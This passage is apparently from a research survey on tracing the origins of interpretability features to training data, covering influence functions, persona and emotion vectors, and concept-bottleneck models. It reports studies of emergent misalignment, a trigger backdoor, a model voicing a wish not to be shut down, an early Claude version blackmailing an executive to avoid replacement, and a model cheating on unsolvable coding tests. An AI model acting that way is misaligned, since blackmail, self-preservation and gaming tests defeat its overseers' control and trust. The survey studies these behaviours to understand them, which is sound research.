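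The documents alone are consistent with other names. One published excerpt is a satirical history of Texas, and another is a news report about awards for sexist remarks, so "offensive views, quoted or mocked" might also fit. The feature often activated most strongly on tokens that were not the most revealing ones. The team therefore used other evidence too. In real chats, the feature fired on offensive passages and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), especially jailbreaks that asked the model to play a character. Steering with the feature produced answers in the style of a comically evil character.

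This is good evidence for the firing and influence claims, and it supports a limited claim about origin. The SAE found the direction in the base model, so the bad advice probably amplified an existing feature instead of creating one. But the evidence does not identify the text that created the feature. The published examples came from WebText, an open collection different from the SAE's training data, and the team wrote only that the model "may learn" such personas during pretraining.

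Even a search of the model's exact training data would have shown only an association between the feature and the text. Once formed, a feature responds to any suitable text, including text the model never saw in training. A news story written today about the Golden Gate Bridge could rank first for the bridge feature even though it played no part in forming it.

The top documents may also account for only a small part of a feature's total activation. If 1,000 documents activate it at strength 30 and a million others at strength 1, the weaker group accounts for 97 percent of the total. Some of the text that shaped a feature may not activate it at all. To learn when to expect deception, a model also needs stories in which a suspicious character turns out to be honest. Those stories could help determine when a "deception" feature stays inactive, yet they would never appear among its top documents.

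In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) went further by training models on the documents they found. They ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated 23 features that could make one of four open models misaligned. The top pages included stories about villains, accounts of domination, and sarcastic writing on many topics. The models' own training data is not public, so the pages came from a similar open collection.

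Fine-tuning a model on a feature's top 1,000 pages raised that feature's activation in 21 of 23 cases, but it did not reliably make the model misaligned. When the team cleaned up the pages and paired them with suitable prompts, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, from a model that was incoherent 32 percent of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the rate reached 10.4 percent with much less incoherence. Questions and answers based on random pages gave 4.0 percent with the same model and training setting. Both the content of the pages and the form of the training examples therefore affected the rate of misaligned answers.

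Neither result establishes where the features came from. A page can strengthen an existing feature without having helped create it, and a page that helped create one during pretraining might have little effect on a finished assistant, which is tuned for questions and answers. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational. The direct test is to add or remove such pages during training, but they did not have the resources to do this.

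## Removing or repeating training examples

The most direct way to test where a feature came from is to change the training data, retrain the model and see whether the feature changes. If sentences containing "because" produced a "causation" feature, deleting them should weaken or delay it. Retraining a model separately for every document that might matter would take too much compute, so researchers first estimate which examples had the largest effect. They then delete or repeat those examples and retrain to check the estimate.

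### How an influence function works

Researchers usually make this estimate with an influence function, which approximates how a measured quantity would change if one training example had slightly more weight in training.

Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to lower its average loss, which measures how badly it predicts the training text. Let $\bar{L}(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $N$ training examples and $L(z,\theta)$ the loss on one example $z$. If we give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the best weights are now the ones that minimise

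$$\bar{L}(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

Before the change, the average loss was at its minimum, so its gradient was zero. The new term adds a gradient of $\epsilon\nabla L(z)$, and the weights move until the two parts cancel. For a small move $\Delta\theta$, the gradient of the average loss becomes $H\Delta\theta$. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Setting $H\Delta\theta+\epsilon\nabla L(z)=0$ gives $\Delta\theta=-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Multiplying this move by the gradient of the measured quantity $f$, and dividing by $\epsilon$, gives the influence of $z$ on $f$:

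$$\mathcal{I}(z,f)=-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

A positive influence means that extra weight on $z$ would raise $f$. Adding a second copy of $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=1/N$, and deleting $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/N$.

Suppose a model has two weights, and its loss has a curvature of 4 along the first and 1 along the second. The gradient of $f$ is (3, 1), so raising either weight raises $f$.

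| | Gradient of the example's loss | Move of the weights per unit of $\epsilon$ | Influence on $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | (−4, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Example B | (0, −3) | (0, 3) | 0 + 3 = 3 |

With 1,000 training examples, a second copy of B would raise $f$ by about 0.003. Without the Hessian, A would score 11 and B would still score 3, which reverses the ranking. A's gradient is large, but the Hessian lowers its score because changing the first weight would sharply increase the loss on the other examples.

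The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is bowl-shaped around it, which is rarely true of a language model. The Hessian is also far too large to compute, with about 200 trillion entries for a model with 14 million weights. Researchers usually use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. The resulting scores are estimates, which researchers can check only by retraining the model.

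Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes applying influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one response studied, a model expressed a desire not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training examples shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, they were about themes such as survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. The largest model's response therefore seems to have depended more on the theme of the training text than on its wording, although retraining the model to check this would have been too expensive.

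A search for matching text would have missed many of those examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, separates methods that look for exact or near-exact copies of a model's output from gradient-based methods like this one, which can also find influential examples that the model never reproduces.

### From a model's loss to a feature's activity

The quantity $f$ can be anything that changes smoothly with the weights. To trace a feature with direction $d$, a researcher can use its average activity on $M$ chosen texts:

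$$f(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} d\cdot a(x_m;\theta)$$

Here $a(x_m;\theta)$ is the model's activation on text $x_m$. A training example now gets a high score if learning from it would make the feature more active on those texts. The choice of texts affects the scores, just as it affects the label someone writes for a feature. If all the texts for a "causation" feature contain "because", examples that teach the model about that word will score high even if they teach it nothing about causation.

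Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied this idea to individual parts of a model. They measured what one part does, and computed the gradients and the Hessian only for that part's own weights $\theta_{\text{sub}}$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} f^\top\, H_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} L(z)$$

This requires much less computation, but it leaves out any example that acts indirectly, by changing an earlier part of the model that feeds into the one under study.

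### Repetitive text and induction heads

Most of their experiments concern induction heads. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and induction heads use this to continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again. Researchers can define this behaviour exactly, which they can't do for deception.

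Chen and colleagues trained four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, using the original recipe and data order. To see when an induction head formed, they repeated a random sequence of tokens and measured the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first. This score rose from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5 over roughly a thousand training steps. They computed an influence score for every training sample in that window. For $f$, they used the head's direct contribution to predicting the correct next token on repeated sequences.

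They then changed the data and retrained. In one experiment, they blocked gradients from the most influential samples so that the model learned nothing from them. In the other, they inserted extra copies of such samples. Each change involved about a tenth of the samples in the window (12 percent when they added copies for the largest model). The window was less than 1 percent of a full Pythia run, although the paper's introduction describes the changed samples as a share of the total training set. For the smallest model, 100,000 samples would be about 0.07 percent of a full run.

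Deleting the influential samples delayed or weakened the head, and repeating them made it form sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. For the smallest model, the team also tested a stricter control, samples matched to the influential ones on repeated two- and three-token sequences, subject area and other properties. These had less effect than the influential samples, so the influence scores reflected more than simple repetition.

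Even so, the top samples were highly repetitive. They included LaTeX (the markup language for mathematical papers), XML (a format for structured data) and apparently meaningless text, such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. The team had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, extract patterns from the top samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised the head's score at the end of the window by 10 to 16 percent, depending on the model.

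A researcher who looked for the origin of induction heads by reading documents about repetition or copying would have missed all of this. Searching by topic could also miss the origins of abstract features. For example, computer code, where changing one line changes a later result, might help form a "causation" feature even if the texts that activate the feature most are all news stories about accidents.

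The experiments support the claim that this kind of text makes the head form faster, but not Chen and colleagues' stronger claim that the deleted samples are necessary for its development. With or without the changes, the heads eventually reached similar scores. The smallest model's head kept developing even when the team blocked a random 95 percent of the samples in part of the window. Influential samples were also spread evenly through the window, and samples from earlier or later steps worked as substitutes.

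These results also do not show that the head would form in a model that never saw repetitive text. The team deleted samples only within the window, so similar text would still appear in any later training.

The evidence for SAE features is much weaker. The paper shows the top samples for two features in Pythia-70M. One feature's samples contain LaTeX-like mathematics, and the other's contain many line breaks. The team did not retrain the model without these samples. Since the samples resemble the text that the features respond to, they add little to a list of the texts that activate each feature most.

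For an SAE feature, the paper suggests computing influence through the feature's own encoder and decoder weights. But researchers train the SAE after the language model, so the model's training never adjusts those weights. A score computed from them would measure how the text could change the SAE. A claim about the feature's origin in the model would require gradients through the model's own weights.

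### Deleting images of snakes

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found that deleting influential examples from the training data of image classifiers had no effect. They trained classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then fitted a probe to detect snakes from the activations in a middle layer, and estimated how much each training image contributed to the probe's predictions. Finally, they deleted the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most influential images, retrained the classifiers and fitted new probes.

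The new probes detected snakes as accurately as before, even after the largest deletion, which removed about 8 percent of the training images. The result was the same for a second concept, a boundary between a finely detailed region and a smooth one, but that test was very coarse because the validation set had only 20 images.

Konz and colleagues conclude that a concept is learned diffusely, from many examples that each contribute a little. That conclusion also fits the results for induction heads. Suppose a head forms once training has provided a fixed amount of useful signal, and the most influential tenth of the samples provides half of it, the highest share that Chen and colleagues report. Deleting those samples would double the time needed, so a head that would have formed after 1,000 steps would form after 2,000, in a run of 143,000. The deletion would have a large effect at step 1,500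 but none by the end of training. Chen and colleagues measured while the head was forming, whereas Konz and colleagues measured after training had finished.

The snake result has another explanation, though. The researchers fitted every new probe on the same labelled images, including snake images they might have deleted from the classifier's training data. A probe can detect snakes by combining general features such as scales, curves and backgrounds, even if the classifier has no specific representation of snakes. The probe's accuracy therefore shows that the information was available, but not that the classifier had learned the concept without those images.

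If concepts form from small contributions across many documents, no short list of documents can be the origin of a "deception" feature. Anyone explaining its origin would have to identify a kind of text and specify whether that text started the feature, sped up its formation or only made it stronger.

### Concept Influence

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that make a model act in an "evil" way. A standard influence function starts from a particular response, so it can favour examples that share incidental details with that response. In one test, a model recommended violent revenge in an answer that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The standard method gave high scores to groups of examples with labels such as "legal terms" and "tax relief".

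They replaced the response with a persona vector, a direction in activation space that earlier researchers had associated with a character trait. If $v$ is the vector for "evil" and $a(x)$ is the activation on a test text, the influence of a training example $z$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

This is the earlier formula with the activity along $v$ as the measured quantity, except that the paper leaves out the minus sign. The gradient is taken with respect to the model's weights, so it avoids the problem with SAE weights.

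They tested the method on four fine-tuning datasets: biased political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to grade-school math problems. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, ranked the examples, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and fine-tuned again. A language model then rated how evil the answers were from 0 to 100.

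Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the score on every dataset, and fine-tuning on only those examples raised it. For insecure code, fine-tuning on the full dataset gave a score near 1, while fine-tuning on only the selected examples gave a score about ten times as high. Concept Influence worked better than standard influence functions on all four datasets. Results were broadly similar for flattery and for Llama 3.1 8B, although insecure code did not make the Llama model misaligned.

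The team also derived two much cheaper methods. If we ignore the Hessian and assume that training on one text changes the activations on another in a simple way, only the match between $v$ and the gradient at the activation remains. The projection difference approximates this by comparing the response in the training example, $y$, with the response the model would have given itself, $y'$:

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

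The vector filter keeps only the first term, $v\cdot a(x,y)$, so the model does not have to write its own responses. This can change which examples look important:

| | Activity along $v$ in the training response | In the model's own response | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Example B | 4 | −1 | 4 | 5 |

The vector filter ranks A first, but the model already responds almost as it would after training on A, so training on B would probably change it more.

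Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence. The vector filter was about 20 times faster than Concept Influence, even without counting the time needed to approximate the Hessian. The vector filter worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions, as with medical advice, but on the mathematics dataset it sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples.

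The vector filter also did well on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. Training on the full dataset raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent of examples that the filter ranked as safest also gave a benchmark score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

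### The label is an assumption

Concept Influence does not test whether the vector is named correctly. It finds examples that increase activity along $v$, whatever $v$ represents. Many of the harmful responses in the opinions dataset contain invented statistics, such as a claim about what 65 percent of Muslims secretly support. If the "evil" vector tracked confident fabrication instead, the method would still retrieve many of these responses. A reader would find them evil and conclude that the label was right.

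One way to avoid this circle is to have people judge the retrieved examples without knowing the label, and to include examples that fit one candidate label but not another. For instance, judges might see an honest description of a cruel plan and a made-up but harmless statistic about gardening. If the statistic ranks higher along the vector, "evil" is probably the wrong name. This method tests what the vector responds to, and works best with the vector filter, which ranks examples by their activity along $v$.

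Retraining tests whether examples make a model more evil, which they can do without being evil themselves. In one mathematics example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The wrong solution doubles 48 instead of halving it, giving a total of 144 instead of 72. No judge would call this solution evil, but removing the highest-ranked examples from that dataset lowered the model's evil score.

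The evil score was based on the model's answers rather than the vector, so the retraining results are independent evidence that the vector is related to the behaviour. But they don't show that "evil" is the right name for it, because removing examples of confident fabrication might also lower the evil score. Researchers could test the name by scoring the retrained models for both evil and fabrication. If "evil" is right, the evil score should fall more than the fabrication score, including on questions where a model can be cruel without stating anything false.

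Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, avoided the assumption by not using a vector at all. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice and had another model score its answers to 44 questions. Their measured quantity was the model's tendency to give the worse-scoring answers to a question instead of the better ones. They then removed a fifth of the training examples in different ways, with 12 training runs for each:

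| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The training examples differed in influence even though all of them were bad advice. In a mixture of good and bad advice, the safety classifier WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and much better than the influence scores did. Yet removing examples by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as removing them using WildGuard. How clearly an example shows a trait is therefore a poor guide to how much the model learns the trait from it.

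The most influential examples also varied from model to model, and the scores worked best on the model used to compute them. A list of the documents that most influenced a feature may therefore apply to only one model.

Like the work on the "toxic persona" feature, these fine-tuning experiments concern a direction the model already had. To find where that direction came from, researchers would have to run the same kind of test on the pretraining data.

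In a small experiment with an artificial backdoor, Kowal and colleagues came closer to studying how a feature forms. They trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a prompt contained a trigger. They then compared crosscoders trained on the models before and after this change to pick out features that seemed new, without using any information about the trigger, and ranked training examples by their influence on these features. The best ranking separated backdoor examples from ordinary ones well, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. This test was not circular because nobody had to name the features first, but a fixed trigger with a fixed response is much easier to trace than deception.

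A wrong label can do practical harm when researchers use it to choose data. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, modelled a Llama model's refusals using 75 labelled SAE features and estimated how each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change the role of each feature. They then removed the examples that mainly affected features other than the intended ones, which improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over fine-tuning on all the examples.

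However, deciding which effects are unintended depends on the labels, and two researchers gave the labels an average quality score of 0.76 out of 1. One feature fired on requests for conspiracy theories and on requests to extract subject lines from business emails. A training example that strengthened this feature could look relevant to safety when it had only taught the model about email. The model of refusal was also weak. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it was right 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for always giving the more common answer.

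### Why Claude answered in Russian

Researchers can also use a description of a model's activations to guess what is wrong with its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language.

In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The word doesn't seem to explain the reply, because the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions from the researchers' natural language autoencoder also referred to Russian before the word appeared. In all five conversations they examined next, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

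The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, from very little evidence, that the user's first language was not English. The team reasoned that faulty fine-tuning data could cause this. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left the response in Russian, the model would learn to detect signs of the original language and answer in it. The team searched the training data and found prompt-response pairs like this.

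The search is good evidence because the hypothesis was specific and could have failed. Mismatched pairs of this kind are unlikely to turn up by chance, and they explain why the model would answer in a language that nobody had used. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report retraining the model without the pairs. They write that the data "corroborated" the hypothesis, while Anthropic says in its announcement that the data "caused" the behaviour. Researchers could test the causal claim by removing the pairs from one copy of the data and the same number of random pairs from another, then comparing how often models retrained on each copy switch languages.

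The faulty pairs would teach a model to recognise English translated from Russian, so the state that the descriptions connected with a Russian-speaking *user* might instead represent translated *text*. Two kinds of prompt would help distinguish these possibilities: an ordinary English message from someone who mentions growing up in Moscow, and an English translation of a Russian recipe with no information about the user. A representation of a Russian-speaking user should activate only on the message, while a representation of translated text should activate on the recipe.

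### Removing a concept before training

The strongest test of where a feature comes from would be to remove the concept from the pretraining data, train a model from scratch and look for the feature. A literature search found no study that has done this for an abstract concept such as deception or causation.

The closest experiment found for this report concerns images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes removing one concrete concept at a time, such as yellow or a sphere, from the data that teaches a model to generate pictures, while keeping it in the data that teaches the model to understand them. The researchers then ask the model to draw the removed concept. This tests whether knowledge passes from understanding pictures to generating them, and the researchers measure the model's pictures, not its features. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual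 Pre-Training?* (2026) instead adds new concepts to a trained model by training it further, and relates how well the model learns them to the structure of the internal circuits that represent them.

Removing an abstract concept such as deception would be much harder than removing yellow. The researchers would first have to decide what counts as deception, a problem they would also face when counting examples of it. A full Pythia run uses about 146 million training sequences. If 1 in 1,000 involves deception, a filter with the error rates from the earlier base-rate example would miss about 15,000 deceptive sequences and discard nearly 3 million harmless ones. The 15,000 left in the data might be enough for a feature to form. The factual relations in the frequency studies needed only a few thousand co-occurrences to become nearly linear, although deception could need more or fewer.

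It is also hard to tell whether removing the examples removed the feature. A probe trained on labelled lies and honest statements could find a direction that separates them even if the model had never learned the concept, as may have happened with the snakes. An SAE doesn't need labels, but most of its features can change when only its random starting weights are changed. A missing "deception" feature would therefore mean little unless it was missing across several SAEs and present in models trained after removing the same amount of random text.

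Narrower deletions would be easier to make and could still distinguish between labels. A researcher could remove every sentence containing a causal connective, such as "because" or "therefore", but keep passages like the one about the frozen water and the burst pipe. If the retrained model still had a feature that fired on causes and their effects, the connectives could not have been its only source. If the feature disappeared, but returned when the researcher restored the sentences containing "because", that would be strong evidence that the word had helped to form it. Even then, the feature might respond to causation in general, so the researcher would still have to test when it fires.

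## Features built from labelled examples

Besides training a probe, researchers can start from a named concept and build a feature by averaging a model's activations over examples of it, or by training part of a network to activate wherever a labeller has marked the concept. As with a probe, anything else that distinguishes the examples from the comparison texts can become part of the feature.

### Subtracting one average from another

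The simplest feature of this kind is a difference-of-means vector. If $D_+$ is a set of texts with the concept, $D_-$ a set without it, and $h(x)$ the model's activation on text $x$, the vector is

$$v=\frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x\in D_+}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x\in D_-}h(x)$$

Suppose an activation has three numbers, and we have two stories about liars and two about honest people:

| Story | Activation $h$ | Score $v\cdot h$ |
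|---|---|---|
| Liar 1 | (4, 4, 2) | 20 |
| Liar 2 | (2, 4, 4) | 16 |
| Honest person 1 | (1, 2, 4) | 8 |
| Honest person 2 | (1, 0, 2) | 2 |

The averages are (3, 4, 3) and (1, 1, 3), so $v$ is (2, 3, 0). The third number varies from story to story but has the same average in both sets, so it cancels. The scores separate the two kinds of story perfectly.

Now suppose the first number tracks deception, the second tracks nervousness, and both liars happen to be nervous. A nervous but honest character with the activation (1, 4, 3) scores 14, while a calm liar with (3, 1, 3) scores 9. Adding stories about calm liars and nervous honest people, rather than more stories about nervous liars, would help because nervousness would then cancel too.

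### Emotion vectors from stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors like these for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each one. They told it not to use the emotion word or its synonyms. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations, and extracted a vector for each emotion.

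*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, calculates each emotion's vector by averaging the activations over all the stories for that emotion, starting at the 50th token of each, and subtracting the average over all 171 emotions. This compares "afraid" with other emotions, not with the absence of emotion. It then removes the directions along which activations vary most across emotionless dialogues, to reduce the effects of topic and style. Some of the resulting vectors are nearly identical. Those for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.974, so evidence for one name is about equally good evidence for the other.

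Anthropic's team first checked the vectors on other text and found that each one activated most strongly on passages clearly linked to its emotion, according to the company's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. In another test, a user said they had taken some Tylenol and asked for advice, and the researchers varied only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

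A story that never names an emotion can still contain words associated with it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story-writing procedure with 12 emotions and replaced the language model's activations with averaged static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. This method identified the right emotion for 41 to 51 percent of stories on new topics, compared with 8.3 percent for guessing. Recognising the emotion in a story is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents more than vocabulary. The Tylenol test is harder to explain by vocabulary because only the number changes, although large numbers might themselves be associated with alarm. Using the same numbers in a sentence about milligrams of flour would test that.

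### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

The team also tested whether the vectors affect what the model does. They gave it pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The model tended to prefer activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with those vectors while the model read an option made it prefer that option more.

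In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 percent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering with "desperate" raised this rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. The released model rarely uses blackmail.

Other vectors had more distinctive effects. Moderate steering with "angry" increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. This pattern supports the name "angry" better than a rise in blackmail alone, since many disturbances might make a model behave worse. The evidence would be stronger if the team had predicted the pattern.

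The coding experiments give evidence that the influence goes beyond emotional wording. The team set programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat passed the tests. Steering with the vector increased cheating, sometimes while the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

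The replication's evidence is weaker. Gemma chose blackmail in 86 of 100 runs without steering, 89 with "desperate" added, 82 with "calm" added and 91 with "calm" subtracted. The order is as expected, but even the largest gap, between 82 and 91, is small enough that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time if steering had no effect.

### What "functional emotion" means

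Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble human emotions and are driven by representations of emotion concepts. This is mainly a claim that these representations influence the model's behaviour. It does not imply that the model feels anything, or that its emotions work as they do in a human brain.

The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters to the text the model is about to write, rather than a lasting mood. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own afterwards. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector was also active while the model read other people's desperate emails. A high reading therefore shows that desperation is relevant at that point, but not whose desperation it is. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that the model also has separate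 representations for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker. It concludes that the evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) reserves the word "functional" for states that reorganise attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, as emotions do in biological systems. Goldenberg argues that Claude's emotion vectors change its output without this wider reorganisation. Both sides accept that the vectors influence behaviour, so their disagreement is partly about the definition of "functional".

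Anthropic also reports that the vectors come from pretraining and that later training changed how strongly they activate. This result does not show which documents produced them.

### A thousand pairs of opposites

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 1,036 concepts related to AI safety. They paired each concept with an opposite, because the choice of opposite changes the vector. For example, they contrasted genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the scoring system without doing the task. A person supplied one sentence explaining each contrast, and language models wrote the rest.

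For each pair, two models wrote 1,000 stories per side in five languages and ten genres. Both stories in a match started from the same setup, which should cancel differences in topic. The whole set of about 2 million stories cost roughly $500. The researchers then extracted vectors from six models and checked how the results depended on the number of stories:

| Stories per side | Chance of ranking a story with the concept above one without it | Cosine similarity of two independent vectors |
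|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81–93% | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 98.5–99.7% | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | not given | 0.994–0.995 |

With eight stories per side, two vectors could point in quite different directions and still classify stories well, so good classification doesn't identify a unique direction for a concept. With 500 stories, the direction is far more repeatable than most SAE features, but its name could still be wrong. If both story-writing models tend to write liars as nervous, every large sample will confound lying with nervousness.

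The team also searched 128,000 real chats and 128,000 web texts for the concepts. For each side of a pair, they took the 128 highest-scoring texts from each collection and used another model to judge whether the highlighted passages expressed the concept. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each model family, and over 98 percent had at least 16. A pair could reach 16 even if the judge rejected seven in eight of one side's candidates. The test also did not measure how many examples the vectors missed.

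A judge scored the steered responses from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept, stuck to the prompt and read fluently. At the best settings, the combined score averaged 1.18 to 1.27, which is evidence that steering influences responses across a wide range of concepts, though control is far from perfect. In one example, a vector contrasting hardiness with helplessness made Llama write about social mobility either as achievable through hard work or as an illusion.

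### Reserving a unit for each concept

Labels can also shape an SAE while it trains. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first trained an SAE on GPT-2 in the usual way, then trained it further with one unit, or slot, reserved for each named concept. In the simpler of their two tasks, the concepts were six kinds of fact about invented people, such as birth date and university.

The extra training had three parts. The first rewarded the correct slot for firing more strongly than the other slots, the second discouraged the ordinary features from duplicating the slots, and the third rewarded the slots for containing enough information to predict the answer. About 10,000 ordinary features were left to represent everything else.

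The researchers then swapped concepts. For example, they could turn on the university slot for a question about a person's birth date and check whether the model gave that person's university instead. These swaps succeeded 94.8 percent of the time, which shows that the slots can control the answer on a small set of clearly defined facts.

Yang and colleagues say that the one-to-one match between SAE features and kinds of fact comes from their supervised training and need not reflect how GPT-2 organises its knowledge. The match does not show that GPT-2 had one unit for each kind of fact before they trained the SAE.

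### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, an AI company, built named concepts into the language model itself. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model with 8 billion parameters that has a layer of concepts just before its output. The full account is in Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The concept layer takes the activation $h$ from the last ordinary layer and divides it into three parts:

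$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

The first sum covers 33,732 named concepts, where $k_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ and $K_i$ is its direction. The second covers about 101,000 "discovered" concepts that the model learned without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts are active on a token.

The output step is linear, so the score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept. Concept $i$ contributes $k_i\,K_i\cdot W_y$ to the score of word $y$, where $W_y$ is the output direction for that word.

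The discovered concepts get their names afterwards, and those names are guesses, like SAE labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes looking at the words each concept promotes most, which revealed concepts for British spellings and for "you" in six languages.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through a concept. But performance dropped sharply when the company trained a smaller model without a residual, so the released model has one.

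### Who labelled the text

The language model Mistral Small 3.1 attached tags to 44 million short chunks of text. Guide Labs grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and removed the incoherent ones. It then had the same model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model learned to apply the resulting concepts and labelled the roughly 11 billion chunks of training text.

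Mistral also rated the smaller model's labels, which averaged 2.94 out of 5. A 3 means the concept is moderately present, and a 2 means it is weakly connected or mentioned in passing. Guide Labs counted 2 as a success because it wanted to miss as few concepts as possible.

The labeller's mistakes can become part of what a concept means. A labeller would probably apply "deception" to a story about a liar, but not to the earlier example of a fake tea review, which reads like an honest one. The training loss treats every unlabelled concept as absent, so it would train the "deception" unit not to fire on the fake review. The unit would learn to detect text about deception.

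The labels also apply to whole chunks, not to individual words. Training estimates the chance that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk from its strength $k_t$ at each token:

$$1-\prod_t(1-k_t)$$

If a chunk has three tokens with strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the result is $1-0.5\times0.8\times1=0.6$. One strong activation anywhere in the chunk makes the result high, so a "causation" unit could satisfy this part of the training by activating only on "because", if that word predicts the label well.

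Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in the text labelled with each of 100 concepts, and found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of cases. In a second round with 34 concepts, annotators rated Mistral's names 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by people 3.50, without knowing where each name came from. This is good evidence that the names fit the words, but the annotators did not check when Steerling's units fire.

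### Measuring whether concept and name match

To test the model itself, Guide Labs listed the words that each concept's direction promotes and had Mistral rate how well they matched the concept's name. For a concept about publishers, words such as "ISBN" and "Penguin" would count as matches. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match with many off-topic words and 4 means a good match with some noise. Mistral had also written the tags and the names, so this test could miss any mistake that Mistral made consistently.

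The company also reports that Steerling scores 96.2 percent on area under the curve, a ranking measure, when detecting named concepts in new text. That means the model has learned to match its labels, including any wrong ones.

Steerling can also retrieve training text similar to an output. It converts the output's activation into the format of a separate text-comparison model and finds the closest of the 11 billion chunks. According to the paper, this does not measure the text's influence on the output. The search would also miss text that shaped the model without resembling its output, as strings of "Aczg" did for induction heads.

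### How much of a prediction the named concepts carry

Guide Labs compared the total size of the concepts' contributions with that of the residual:

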